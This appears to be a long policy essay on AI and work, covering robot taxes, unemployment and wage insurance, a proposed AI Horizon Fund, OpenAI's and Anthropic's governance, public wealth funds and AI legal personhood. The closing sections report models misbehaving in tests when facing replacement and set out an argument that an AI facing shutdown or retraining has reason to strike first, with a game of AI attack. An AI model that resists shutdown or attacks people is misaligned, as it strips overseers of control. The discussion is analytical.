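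About half of the fall in the capital rate came from more generous depreciation rules, which set how fast a company may deduct the price of equipment from its taxable profit. A company taxed at 21 per cent that buys a $1 million machine saves $42,000 a year if it spreads the deduction evenly over five years, but $210,000 in the first year if it can deduct the full price immediately. Congress let this immediate deduction shrink after 2022 and restored it permanently in 2025, so the 5 per cent estimate is again closer to current law than the 10 per cent one. The tax journalist Leddy reports that some Democratic senators want to end the immediate deduction for data centres.

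Europe's tax systems also tax labour more heavily than capital. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) puts the average rate in the EU at 37.0 per cent on labour and 19.6 per cent on capital. The gap ranges from 7 percentage points in the Netherlands and Luxembourg to 29 in Slovakia. The capital rates are averages over all capital income, including some from self-employment and property, so they do not show how much tax a company would pay on one more machine.

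The technology think tank ITIF (2020) disputed the economists' measurement of the two American tax rates and warned that higher taxes on machinery would slow wage growth. The Tax Foundation objected that the case against self-checkout machines leaves out the productive work shop workers can do when they no longer run the tills. Defenders of the full deduction can also argue that companies deduct wages immediately too, so the tax on profits treats wages and machinery alike. This is a good argument about corporate tax, but it leaves in place the income and payroll taxes that apply only to people's pay, although workers get pension rights in return for some of the payroll tax.

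Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculated that the best tax rates would be 18.22 per cent on labour and 26.65 per cent on capital, whereas the present system taxes labour more heavily than capital. Labour should be taxed less in their model because other flaws in the labour market already reduce employment. Moving to these rates would raise employment by 4.02 per cent and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent. Overall welfare would rise only slightly, by the equivalent of a 0.38 per cent increase in consumption, partly because people value the free time they would give up.

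### What a robot tax would do

If Congress will not change the general rates, the same model supports a tax of 10.15 per cent on machines in tasks that people could do nearly as well. Employers would then automate those tasks only where doing so saved more than the tax, which would spare jobs whose automation adds little output. The tax would raise employment by 1.14 per cent. The worker in the example above would still be replaced, because the machine's cost would rise only to $92.76.

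A proportional tax on profits would not save her job either, because, as *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out, it leaves the choice to automate unchanged. If the government takes 30 per cent of the employer's $15.79 gain, the employer still gains $11.05 by buying the machine. A charge of $20 on each machine would reverse the decision. Politicians often call both measures robot taxes, and *Position* (2026) includes a higher corporate tax rate in its list of existing robot tax proposals.

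Two other economic studies justify a robot tax as a way to reduce inequality. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles assume that people already in routine jobs cannot retrain, while the young can choose other work. A tax on robots then supports the wages of the workers who cannot retrain. In their model, the best rate is about 5 per cent in the first decade and falls to zero once those workers have retired, because after that the tax would only discourage useful machines.

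Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning explain in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023) why the best tax rate on robots is small. An income tax can already move money from people who gain from robots to people who lose. A robot tax helps further only by narrowing the wage gap before income tax applies, and it reduces output somewhat. Using estimates of robots' effect on American wages, they put the best rate between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value. That rate may even fall as automation spreads and inequality grows.

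Both results depend on conditions that AI could change. Guerreiro and his colleagues would end the tax because young people can move into non-routine work, but some of that work is what language models do best. Costinot and Werning's figures are for industrial robots, which affected a small part of the workforce. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites newer research in which taxing AI, as opposed to ordinary capital, can become worthwhile once office workers are worse off than manual workers.

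The tax would be harder to collect than to calculate. A customs officer can count robot arms, but an accounting program may automate one clerk's job and help another do hers. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) found that a simulated 15 per cent robot tax raised about 1.5 per cent of output from physical robots and nothing from the profits on AI software, which companies can book in another country. A levy on digital services raised 3.7 per cent. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) found in its model that a tax that deters companies from replacing workers also destroys its own base, so it cannot both stop replacement and pay for a large welfare programme.

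Governments could tax layoffs, which would not require a legal definition of a robot. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers among its options. American states already charge employers more for unemployment insurance if their former staff claim more benefits. But a layoff tax would give employers a reason to hire fewer people, and an employer that stopped recruiting instead of laying people off would pay nothing.

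South Korea has come closest to a robot tax, though it reduced a tax credit for automation rather than taxing robots directly. Companies could deduct 3 to 7 per cent of their spending on automation equipment from their tax bills, depending on their size. In 2017 the government decided to cut this credit by up to two percentage points, which added at most 2 million won to the after-tax cost of a 100 million won machine. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a study suggesting that the change may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. In 2023 South Korean factories still had about one robot for every ten workers, the highest density in the world. The episode supports removing subsidies for automation more than it supports a new tax, because officials only had to change a credit they already administered.

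### Nine ways to steer AI

Tax reform is one of nine policy directions in the 2026 paper by Acemoglu and colleagues on pro-worker AI. The paper describes several market failures but does not pair them with remedies, so the pairs in the table are an interpretation.

| Direction | What governments would do | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to create demand for tools that support nurses and teachers | Developers build automation because they expect customers to want lower costs |
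| Expertise in government | Set up a federal group to advise other agencies on AI | Agencies lack the knowledge to use their buying power, which is a failure of government |
| Research grants | Fund research on how people and AI can work well together | Companies neglect tools that need years of investment |
| Competition for excellence | Offer prizes instead of ordering to a fixed specification | Public money can protect weak ideas from competition |
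| Tax | Equalise the tax on hiring and training people with the tax on equipment and software | Tax makes machines artificially cheap |
| Private competition | Block harmful mergers and predatory pricing | Dominant companies draw start-ups into their own automation business |
| Worker voice | Give workers a part in decisions, and limit untested AI and intrusive monitoring | Managers may automate to capture workers' pay, even if output falls |
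| Expertise theft | Give people rights over work that companies use to train AI | Companies use expertise without paying for it |
| Licensing | Relax rules on which occupations may do which tasks | Established professions keep out people whom AI has made capable |

Governments have the most influence over the first of these. They fund 43 per cent of American health spending and 92 per cent of spending on schools. After a 2009 law offered hospitals money for electronic records and penalised those without them, adoption rose from about 10 per cent of hospitals to nearly all of them in under a decade. This shows that public money can spread a technology quickly. It is weaker evidence that officials can choose one that staff will like, and many doctors have since complained about the hours they spend typing.

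The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, doubts that officials can choose pro-worker AI. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that technology's effects on jobs result from millions of decisions that no planner can foresee. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service, even though the machines had looked like a threat to tellers. Like Gans, AEI wants government to identify a market failure before it intervenes, and otherwise to keep to education, competition and safety nets.

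The history of bank teller jobs supports the point about prediction better than it supports AEI's optimism. The number of tellers held up for decades after cash machines arrived, then fell sharply from about 2010 as customers moved to online banking. An official could easily have predicted a rapid decline in 1975 or assumed in 2005 that the jobs were safe, and would have been wrong either time.

However, the objection applies mainly to policies that require officials to pick tools, such as grants and purchasing. Equal tax rates, merger control and ownership of one's work do not depend on a forecast. The present tax system already favours one kind of investment, so leaving it unchanged is also a policy choice. The licensing proposal would reduce government control, and it conflicts with laws like Illinois's. A rule that reserves therapy for licensed professionals protects their pay, while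 a looser rule might let less qualified counsellors with a good AI tool treat some of their patients.

### Unemployment insurance, wage insurance and retraining

Laws and taxes that slow or redirect automation will not save every job. American unemployment insurance replaces part of a worker's pay, usually for up to 26 weeks, but Hertel-Fernandez notes that a shrinking proportion of unemployed people claim it. States also cap the weekly payment, so better-paid workers get a smaller share of their pay. In 2025 Arizona paid at most $320 a week, or 27 per cent of a $1,200 weekly salary. Claimants must also have worked recently, so a graduate who has not yet found a job normally gets nothing.

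Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one part of the difference in wages. An American programme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign trade paid half the difference for two years, up to $10,000 in total. Someone who went from $48,000 a year to $38,000 would have received $5,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and just below the age limit in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). Those who qualified returned to work sooner and had higher total earnings over the following years, and the extra tax they paid covered the programme's cost. The programme has taken no new groups of workers since its legal authority lapsed in 2022. Brookings reports that Anthropic has proposed some form of wage insurance for the age of AI. Wage insurance would help less if AI made suitable jobs scarce, because people have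 to find a new job to receive it.

Politicians of both American parties favour retraining, but its record is mixed. A trial for the Department of Labor randomly divided more than 30,000 job seekers into three groups. The first could get only basic help, such as job listings. The second could also get one-to-one advice, and the third could get advice and money for training. After 30 months, the advice had raised earnings, but the offer of training money had not raised them further. Many people in the other groups had found training elsewhere, which made any benefit harder to detect.

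Help for people who had lost jobs to trade looks better. Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) compared similar people who did and did not get help, using the fact that some officials approved more applications than others and applicants could not choose who handled their case. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year. The help included longer unemployment benefits as well as training, so training may not explain the whole gain.

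The best results come from programmes that train people for jobs that local employers need to fill. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomised trials of such programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that earnings rose by 14 to 39 per cent in the year after training. Most participants had been on low pay, and the programmes selected applicants who seemed likely to finish. A 50-year-old accountant might gain much less, since even a good new job could pay less than her old one.

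These results support careful, job-specific training and good advice, but give little support to a general promise to retrain everyone. AI also makes it harder to choose which job to train for, because anyone starting a two-year course has to guess what machines will still be unable to do when it ends. Brookings recommends nursing and the building trades, which are short of workers and less vulnerable to AI, but it doesn't call them future-proof.

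### Senator Kelly's AI Horizon Fund

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act on 24 September 2026. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) describes how it would work:

1. The largest technology companies would pay three new taxes: one on revenue from digital advertising, one on AI use, measured by the data that AI generates, and one on AI firms' "excess profits".
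2. The money would go into a federal AI Horizon Fund. The government would start it with $30 billion, which the fund would repay over time, and a council with members from labour, higher education and workforce development would oversee it.
3. The fund would support paid service posts that lead to careers in work based on judgement, trust and physical presence. It would also help entrepreneurs and small businesses.
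4. Unemployment benefits would rise to at least 75 per cent of a worker's previous pay for 26 weeks.

For the Arizona worker on $1,200 a week, the weekly benefit would rise from $320 to $900. The extra $580 a week adds up to $15,080 over 26 weeks, so the initial $30 billion could cover the increase for about two million such workers if the fund paid for nothing else. Kelly's office did not tell Roll Call how much the taxes would raise each year, so it is impossible to judge how long the fund could keep making these payments.

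Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, argues in *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) that the service posts may be the most useful part of the bill for young people, who could take one without first losing a job. The presidents of the Teamsters and the American Federation of Teachers also back the bill in that document.

The taxes are less sound. According to the tax columnist Leahey (2026), the bill taxes "computational processing" by the unit and defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of data. A 10,000-word contract takes up about 60 kilobytes as plain text, or six units, while a 20-megabyte video clip comes to 2,000 units. The tax on a program that replaced a lawyer's assistant could therefore be far lower than the tax on one that made holiday videos. The excess profits tax may also raise little at first from OpenAI, Anthropic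 and xAI, which Ramzanali notes are not profitable.

The bill is mainly a buffer, because its taxes fall on technology companies and not on the employers who replace people. An insurer that replaced 200 claims handlers with a chatbot would pay more only if the chatbot's supplier raised its price, and an insurer that used the same chatbot to help its staff would face the same increase. In late September the bill had no co-sponsors. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, Kelly will have to introduce it again.

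### Sharing the remaining work

Shifts matter most if AI permanently reduces the need for human work, because buffers are designed for people who will find another job. Suppose a company's 100 employees each work 40 hours a week, a total of 4,000 hours, and AI cuts the work to 3,200 hours. The company could keep 80 people on 40 hours or all 100 on 32. If it kept all 100 at full weekly pay, its wage bill would stay the same and the workers would get the whole gain as free time. If it cut their pay in line with their hours, the owners would save as much as they would by dismissing 20 people, but all 100 workers would share the loss of income.

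A large trial gives some support to the first version. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues (2025) followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries that moved to a four-day week without cutting pay. The employees' burnout fell and their job satisfaction rose, compared with staff at 12 companies that kept their usual hours. The organisations had volunteered, presumably because they expected to manage in four days. A company whose rivals had dismissed a fifth of their staff would find it harder to afford full pay for shorter hours, unless the law required every company to offer the same terms.

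## Company structures and funds meant to spread the gains

If machines take over much of the work, much of the income will go to whoever owns the machines. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a duty to humanity into their founding documents, and researchers and politicians have proposed other ways to give the public a share of AI profits. A promise to share future profits costs a company little until it succeeds. After that, the promise will hold only if someone outside management has the power and a reason to enforce it.

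### What a public benefit corporation owes

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs). PBCs are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. In Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, that benefit is developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

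Delaware law does not set how much weight directors must give each interest. Directors meet the duty if they inform themselves, have no personal interest in the decision and reach a conclusion that a person of sound judgement could approve. A PBC would almost certainly comply if its directors considered the interests of clerks whose jobs its software would replace, then decided to sell the software anyway.

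The clerks could not sue in any case, because only shareholders can enforce the balancing duty. Together, those suing must own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, either 2 per cent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. In May 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so a lawsuit would have needed shareholders with about $19 billion of stock. Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), so about 24,000 shares are now enough. But shareholders can also use the rule to claim that directors have neglected their financial interests, and they have more reason to do that than to sue on behalf of humanity.

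### OpenAI's three structures

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, which has no owners and must serve its charitable purpose. In its 2018 Charter, it declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised that if another safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. But the Charter is not a contract, and OpenAI decides for itself whether a project qualifies.

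Training large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the non-profit's control. It capped investors' returns at 100 times their investment, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring freeing it to go public*. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above the caps would go to the non-profit.

On 17 November 2023, the non-profit's directors dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but they could not make employees stay or investors keep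 funding the company.

OpenAI's next plan would have left the non-profit mostly giving out grants. Lawfare reports that critics appealed to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who enforce the purposes of charities, and that on 5 May 2025 the company announced the non-profit would keep control. OpenAI completed the conversion that October. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft received 27 per cent. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* valued the Foundation's stake at $130 billion.

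The conversion also abolished the profit cap, which changed how much the public could gain. If investors' caps had added up to $1 trillion, for example, a total payout of $800 billion to OpenAI's owners would have left the non-profit with nothing, whereas a 26 per cent stake would give it $208 billion. From a payout of $10 trillion, it would have received $9 trillion under the cap but would now receive $2.6 trillion. In this example, the new arrangement is better for the non-profit if the payout is below about $1.35 trillion, and much worse in the extreme success for which OpenAI designed the cap. The non-profit will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap.

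Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, examined whether profit would dilute the safety mission, whether the non-profit kept control and whether it received fair treatment, according to Cozen O'Connor's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments*. The two attorneys general obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. The main ones settle who can overrule whom:

- The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them.
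- Those directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions on safety and security.
- The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

Altman or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, but the committee can block him and the directors can dismiss him. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called this a substantial improvement on the original plan, but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

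Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano have more distance from the company. Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's meetings without a vote.

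OpenAI's mission takes priority over shareholders' interests on safety and security matters, but not on employment. When its directors decide whether to sell software that replaces call handlers, they can weigh shareholders' interests as the directors of any other public benefit corporation would. The public's financial claim is the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company, from which the Foundation has committed an initial $25 billion.

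### Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic has always been a for-profit company. Its safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has up to five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The Trust holds a single special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that before the listing, holders of ordinary shares elected two of the other directors and outside investors elected one. A general shareholder vote now fills all three seats, and another special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of that vote. Holders of ordinary voting shares, including members of the public who bought them in November, have the remaining 49.9 per cent. Outside investors therefore lost their seat, the founders gained control of three,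 and the Trust kept its majority. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company but have no general vote. They still have influence through contracts, because Anthropic depends on its suppliers for computing power and some of its financing.

If the founders cannot agree, their special share follows the public's votes. The share lapses after the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* describes as a traditional defence against hostile takeovers.

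The Trust's four directors can outvote the other three if they vote together, but the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule sending decisions about dangerous models to the board. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. In early October, loops argued that Anthropic should publish the trust agreement. It had not yet done so, and outsiders therefore could not check the terms on which shareholders might dissolve the Trust.

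| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The Trust chooses four and the founders control the vote for three |
| Who can stop a release | The Foundation's safety committee, explicitly | The board supervises management, but Frazier found no explicit rule |
| Who can go to court | Attorneys general over the charity's purpose, shareholders over the company's | Shareholders |
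| Stake set aside for public benefit | 26 per cent, held by a separate charity | 5 per cent, held by a fund that the company owns |

Anthropic created that fund in October. Its 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the listing price. The board may add another 2 per cent of the company each time Anthropic's value rises by 50 per cent above a baseline. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) suggests that the fund might make large donations or pay money directly to particular groups, and gives disruption to workers as an example of a problem it could address.

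Because Anthropic wholly owns the fund, no displaced worker has a right to a payment and no separate charity has a duty to demand one. The founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their shares to charitable causes. Each holds about 240 million shares, so the pledge was worth roughly $112 billion at the listing price, more than the fund. The people who control the company keep most of the say over where the money from both the fund and the pledge goes.

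### The Windfall Clause

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a firmer commitment, a binding contract requiring an AI developer to give away part of its profits if they became enormous compared with the world economy. Their illustrative rates work like income tax bands, so each applies only to the profit within its band. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion a year.

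| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate on that band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Up to $120 billion | 0 |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | Above $12 trillion | 50 per cent |

A firm earning $500 billion would owe nothing on the first $120 billion and 1 per cent of the other $380 billion, or $3.8 billion. That is less than 1 per cent of its profit and about 46 cents for each person on Earth. A firm earning $2 trillion would owe $170.8 billion, with $10.8 billion from the second band and $160 billion from the third. OpenAI ran at a loss in 2026 and would have owed nothing. Anthropic would also have owed nothing. Mowshowitz cites its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion and its adjusted operating margin as 11 per cent, which implies a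 profit of about $7 billion a year at that rate.

The high threshold is deliberate. A company that thinks a windfall unlikely gives up little by signing, and it may gain goodwill with staff and governments. But help could then arrive long after the harm. If 10,000 companies each used AI to save $50 million in wages, together they would gain $500 billion, yet none would come near the threshold. A developer could also keep its profits down by spending more on computing power. At ordinary levels of success, the OpenAI Foundation's 26 per cent stake would be worth far more than such a pledge. If OpenAI made a $500 billion profit and paid it all out, the Foundation would receive $130 billion.

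An advantage of a contract is that a court can enforce it, provided it names someone with the right to sue. Enforcement would be hardest against a company earning more than a tenth of world output, because the company could probably outspend any court or government that challenged it.

### Public funds and Alaska's dividend

Governments could take shares in AI companies and pay the returns to citizens. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a public fund holding half the stock of the major AI companies, which would be worth about $7 trillion. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* that 69 per cent of survey respondents supported such a transfer. President Trump has also discussed public stakes with AI companies, but Stan (2026) noted in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that there was no legal mechanism for them in June.

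OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in its policy document, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). It also suggested taxing capital more and labour less, trying out four-day weeks without pay cuts, and expanding help automatically when job losses pass set levels. In July the company reportedly offered the government 1 to 5 per cent of its shares to start the fund, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*.

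How much each person receives depends on the size of the stake. At the $850 billion valuation Stan gives, 5 per cent of OpenAI is worth $42.5 billion. If a fund paid out 4 per cent of its value each year to 340 million Americans, that stake would give each of them $5. Sanders's $7 trillion would give each about $820, which would help a poor household but not replace anyone's wages.

Alaska has run a similar fund since 1976. The state saves at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, invests the money in shares and other assets around the world, and since 1982 has paid every resident a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu (2022) compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that had followed similar trends before the payments began. They found no fall in overall employment, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage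 points. Some people probably worked less, but residents also spent their dividends locally, which created jobs.

Larger payments have had a clearer effect on work. In a trial that Altman helped to fund, Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. Those who received the larger payment were about 2 percentage points less likely to work and worked roughly 1.3 fewer hours a week. The reduction is modest, and a society short of jobs might welcome it. Neither study shows how people would behave if the payments were enough to live on and lasted for life.

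Alaska also shows how a dividend can shrink. In 2016 the governor, facing a budget deficit, vetoed about half of the payment, cutting it to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the veto because the constitution protects the fund's savings but not the dividend. Two years later voters elected a governor who promised to restore the full amount, but in most years since, legislators have approved smaller dividends than the old formula would have paid.

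An AI fund would carry risks that Alaska's fund avoids. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that AI companies are very unlike the industries that usually finance sovereign wealth funds. Alaska collects royalties on a resource it largely owns and spreads the proceeds over many investments, while an AI fund would start with shares in a handful of companies that could all fall together. A government that owned half of OpenAI would also lose money whenever its own regulators blocked a profitable model. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want public stakes partly as insurance against regulation. Defenders such as Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership. A fund that held a small slice of every listed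 company would depend less on a few AI firms, reduce the government's conflict of interest as a regulator, and collect gains from the firms that use AI.

### Whether income can stand in for work

Pope Leo holds that financial help cannot be the only response to poverty, so on his view even a generous dividend would not be enough. Supporters of a post-work economy disagree because they do not see employment as the goal. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams, in *Inventing the Future* (2015), call for full automation with a basic income. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that most paid work is bad for the people who do it, and that they could find meaning in games, friendship and learning.

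To separate the value of work from the value of its pay, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to receive paid work, a similar amount of money without work, or neither. Work improved mental wellbeing much more than money alone did, and about two-thirds of the workers were willing to continue for a while without pay. This supports Leo, but a refugee camp offers few other ways to fill a day or feel useful, so work may matter less to people who have clubs, universities and the freedom to travel.

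Clemens Hetschko and colleagues, however, found in *Changing Identity* (2014) that unemployed Germans became noticeably more satisfied with life when they reached retirement, although they had no more work than before. Society no longer expected them to work. Part of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to meet that expectation, which could fade if few people had jobs. The change would probably be hardest for the first generation, who would lose their work while their neighbours still judged them by it.

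### When governments no longer need workers

A dividend could meet every material need and still leave its recipients dependent on those who pay it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to run them. A government funded by income tax has to keep its workers productive and needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. If AI companies supplied most of its revenue and AI systems did most of its work, it could ignore its citizens with few consequences.

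The argument goes further than Brynjolfsson's Turing Trap, because losses in one area make losses in others more likely. Companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Weaker laws then leave people with a smaller share of income and less money to defend their interests. This can happen without any AI system planning a takeover, since each company or government may simply be trying to keep up with its rivals.

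Norway discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and its government has since received huge revenues that do not depend on citizens' wages. The country remained a democracy and put much of the money into a public fund. Many states that became rich from oil before they had strong elections and courts did not do the same. This suggests that people can keep control of such wealth if they secure their rights first.

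But Norway's example addresses only the part of the argument about revenue. Its government still needs Norwegians to teach, police and fight, and they could refuse. The reply would be more convincing if a country had stayed democratic without needing its people for any of that work, but no country has yet been in that position. The terms of a public stake matter as well as its size. A fund that held the non-voting shares Anthropic issues to its business partners would receive the same profits per share as other investors, but it would have almost no say in what the company did.

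## Whether AI systems should have legal standing

The law treats AI systems as property, however capable they become. An AI agent that orders stock for a shop acts for its owner or user. It cannot own the stock, sue a supplier who fails to deliver, or pay for damage out of its own money. Some scholars want to make AI systems parties under the law, which would be the strongest form of coexistence.

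Legal personhood means the ability to hold rights and duties, and the law can grant it in part. A company can own land and sign contracts, but it cannot vote or marry. People give three reasons for extending some form of personhood to AI, and often confuse them.

| Reason | Why it might justify personhood | Rights it supports | Must the AI be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience | A separate legal person makes it easier to trade and to know whom to sue, as with companies | Owning property, making contracts, suing and being sued | No |
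| The machine's own interests | Anything that can suffer deserves protection, as animals do | Freedom from cruelty, perhaps from deletion | Usually, though some philosophers think having goals is enough |
| Human safety | A machine with something to lose has less reason to attack people | Owning property, making contracts, claiming damages | No |

The arguments from convenience and safety support similar rights for AI systems, but they differ in who is meant to benefit. A company's property ultimately benefits its owners, whereas the safety argument works only if the AI system can use what it earns for its own goals.

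### Electronic persons and AI-run companies

Lawyers treated non-human entities as legal persons for convenience long before computers existed. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) traces the idea to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, which let a monastery hold certain rights although it had no soul.

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. This was the most controversial of the options its resolution listed for compensating people harmed by robots, which also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against the idea. They argued that it overestimated what robots could do, that a legal status modelled on a human's would give robots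 human rights, and that companies and trusts were not suitable models because people direct them. The Commission never proposed the status, and in October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

Delaware, the legal home of many American companies, may soon allow AI agents to manage companies from day to day. A state committee drafted a bill in June 2026 to create this kind of company, called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, explain that an AIC could own property, take on debts, sue and be sued. A single person or organisation would own it and have to give it enough capital. An owner who met this requirement and did not use the AIC for fraud or a wilful breach of the law would not have to pay its debts.

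AICs would operate only in a supervised 30-month trial. They could not engage in banking, they would have to log their activities, and officials could suspend them. Neither of the proposal's advocates is neutral, since Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading work on the framework. Jenkins (2026), who writes for a corporate law website, asks why anyone would want to protect "the owners of Skynet", the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, from liability. He says the bill will probably reach legislators in 2027.

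Ordinary companies also protect their owners from liability, but running hundreds of them takes work, and AI could eliminate almost all of that work. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) gives the abstract of a paper on this problem by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank. If an owner puts $5 million into an AI-run delivery company and one of its vans causes $4 million of damage, the company can pay in full. If the owner had split the business into 100 companies with $50,000 each, the victim could recover only $50,000.

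Zucca adds that many of these entities would run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once. Delaware's capital rule would therefore protect victims only if regulators based the required capital on the damage an AIC could do and counted linked AICs together.

### The machine's own interests

Philosophers disagree about whether a being needs only some kind of experience to have moral claims, or must also feel pleasure and pain. Scientists disagree about what produces experience. Hoel and Aguirre argue that human-like rights require a unified consciousness that lasts over time and has good and bad experiences. They think the architecture of today's neural networks makes consciousness unlikely. They add that even a conscious model would lack the kind of consciousness personhood requires if it ran as a swarm of copies. That argument is stronger against granting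 AI citizenship than against banning cruelty to it, since an animal's pain matters even if the animal has no lasting sense of self.

Anthropic calls its model's moral status "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In 2025 the company let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. It also promised that, for as long as it exists, it would keep the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every model it had publicly released. One reason it gave for this promise was safety, because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. These steps cost little and give Claude no legal rights.

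### The argument from human safety

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, set consciousness aside. By an AI system's goal, they mean the results its actions tend to bring about. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some future AI systems will have goals that conflict with people's, will plan around what people are likely to do, and will be about as powerful as people. Humans can simply switch off much weaker systems, and much stronger ones may have no need to bargain.
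2. The law lets a company shut down or retrain such a system. The company has good reason to do so, because a system that shares 40 per cent of its goals is worth less than a replacement that shares 80 per cent.
3. Shutdown would stop the system from achieving its goal, so it has a reason to strike first. People who foresee this have a reason to strike even earlier.
4. Threats of punishment do not help, because the system already expects the worst.
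5. A peace treaty would not help either, since no court would survive to enforce it against the winner. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as a vaccine design in exchange for computing time.
6. Repeated trade makes both sides richer, until each would lose more by attacking than it could gain.

A simple game with illustrative numbers shows how trade could change the incentives. The first number in each cell is what people get and the second is what the AI system gets.

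| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| People attack | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

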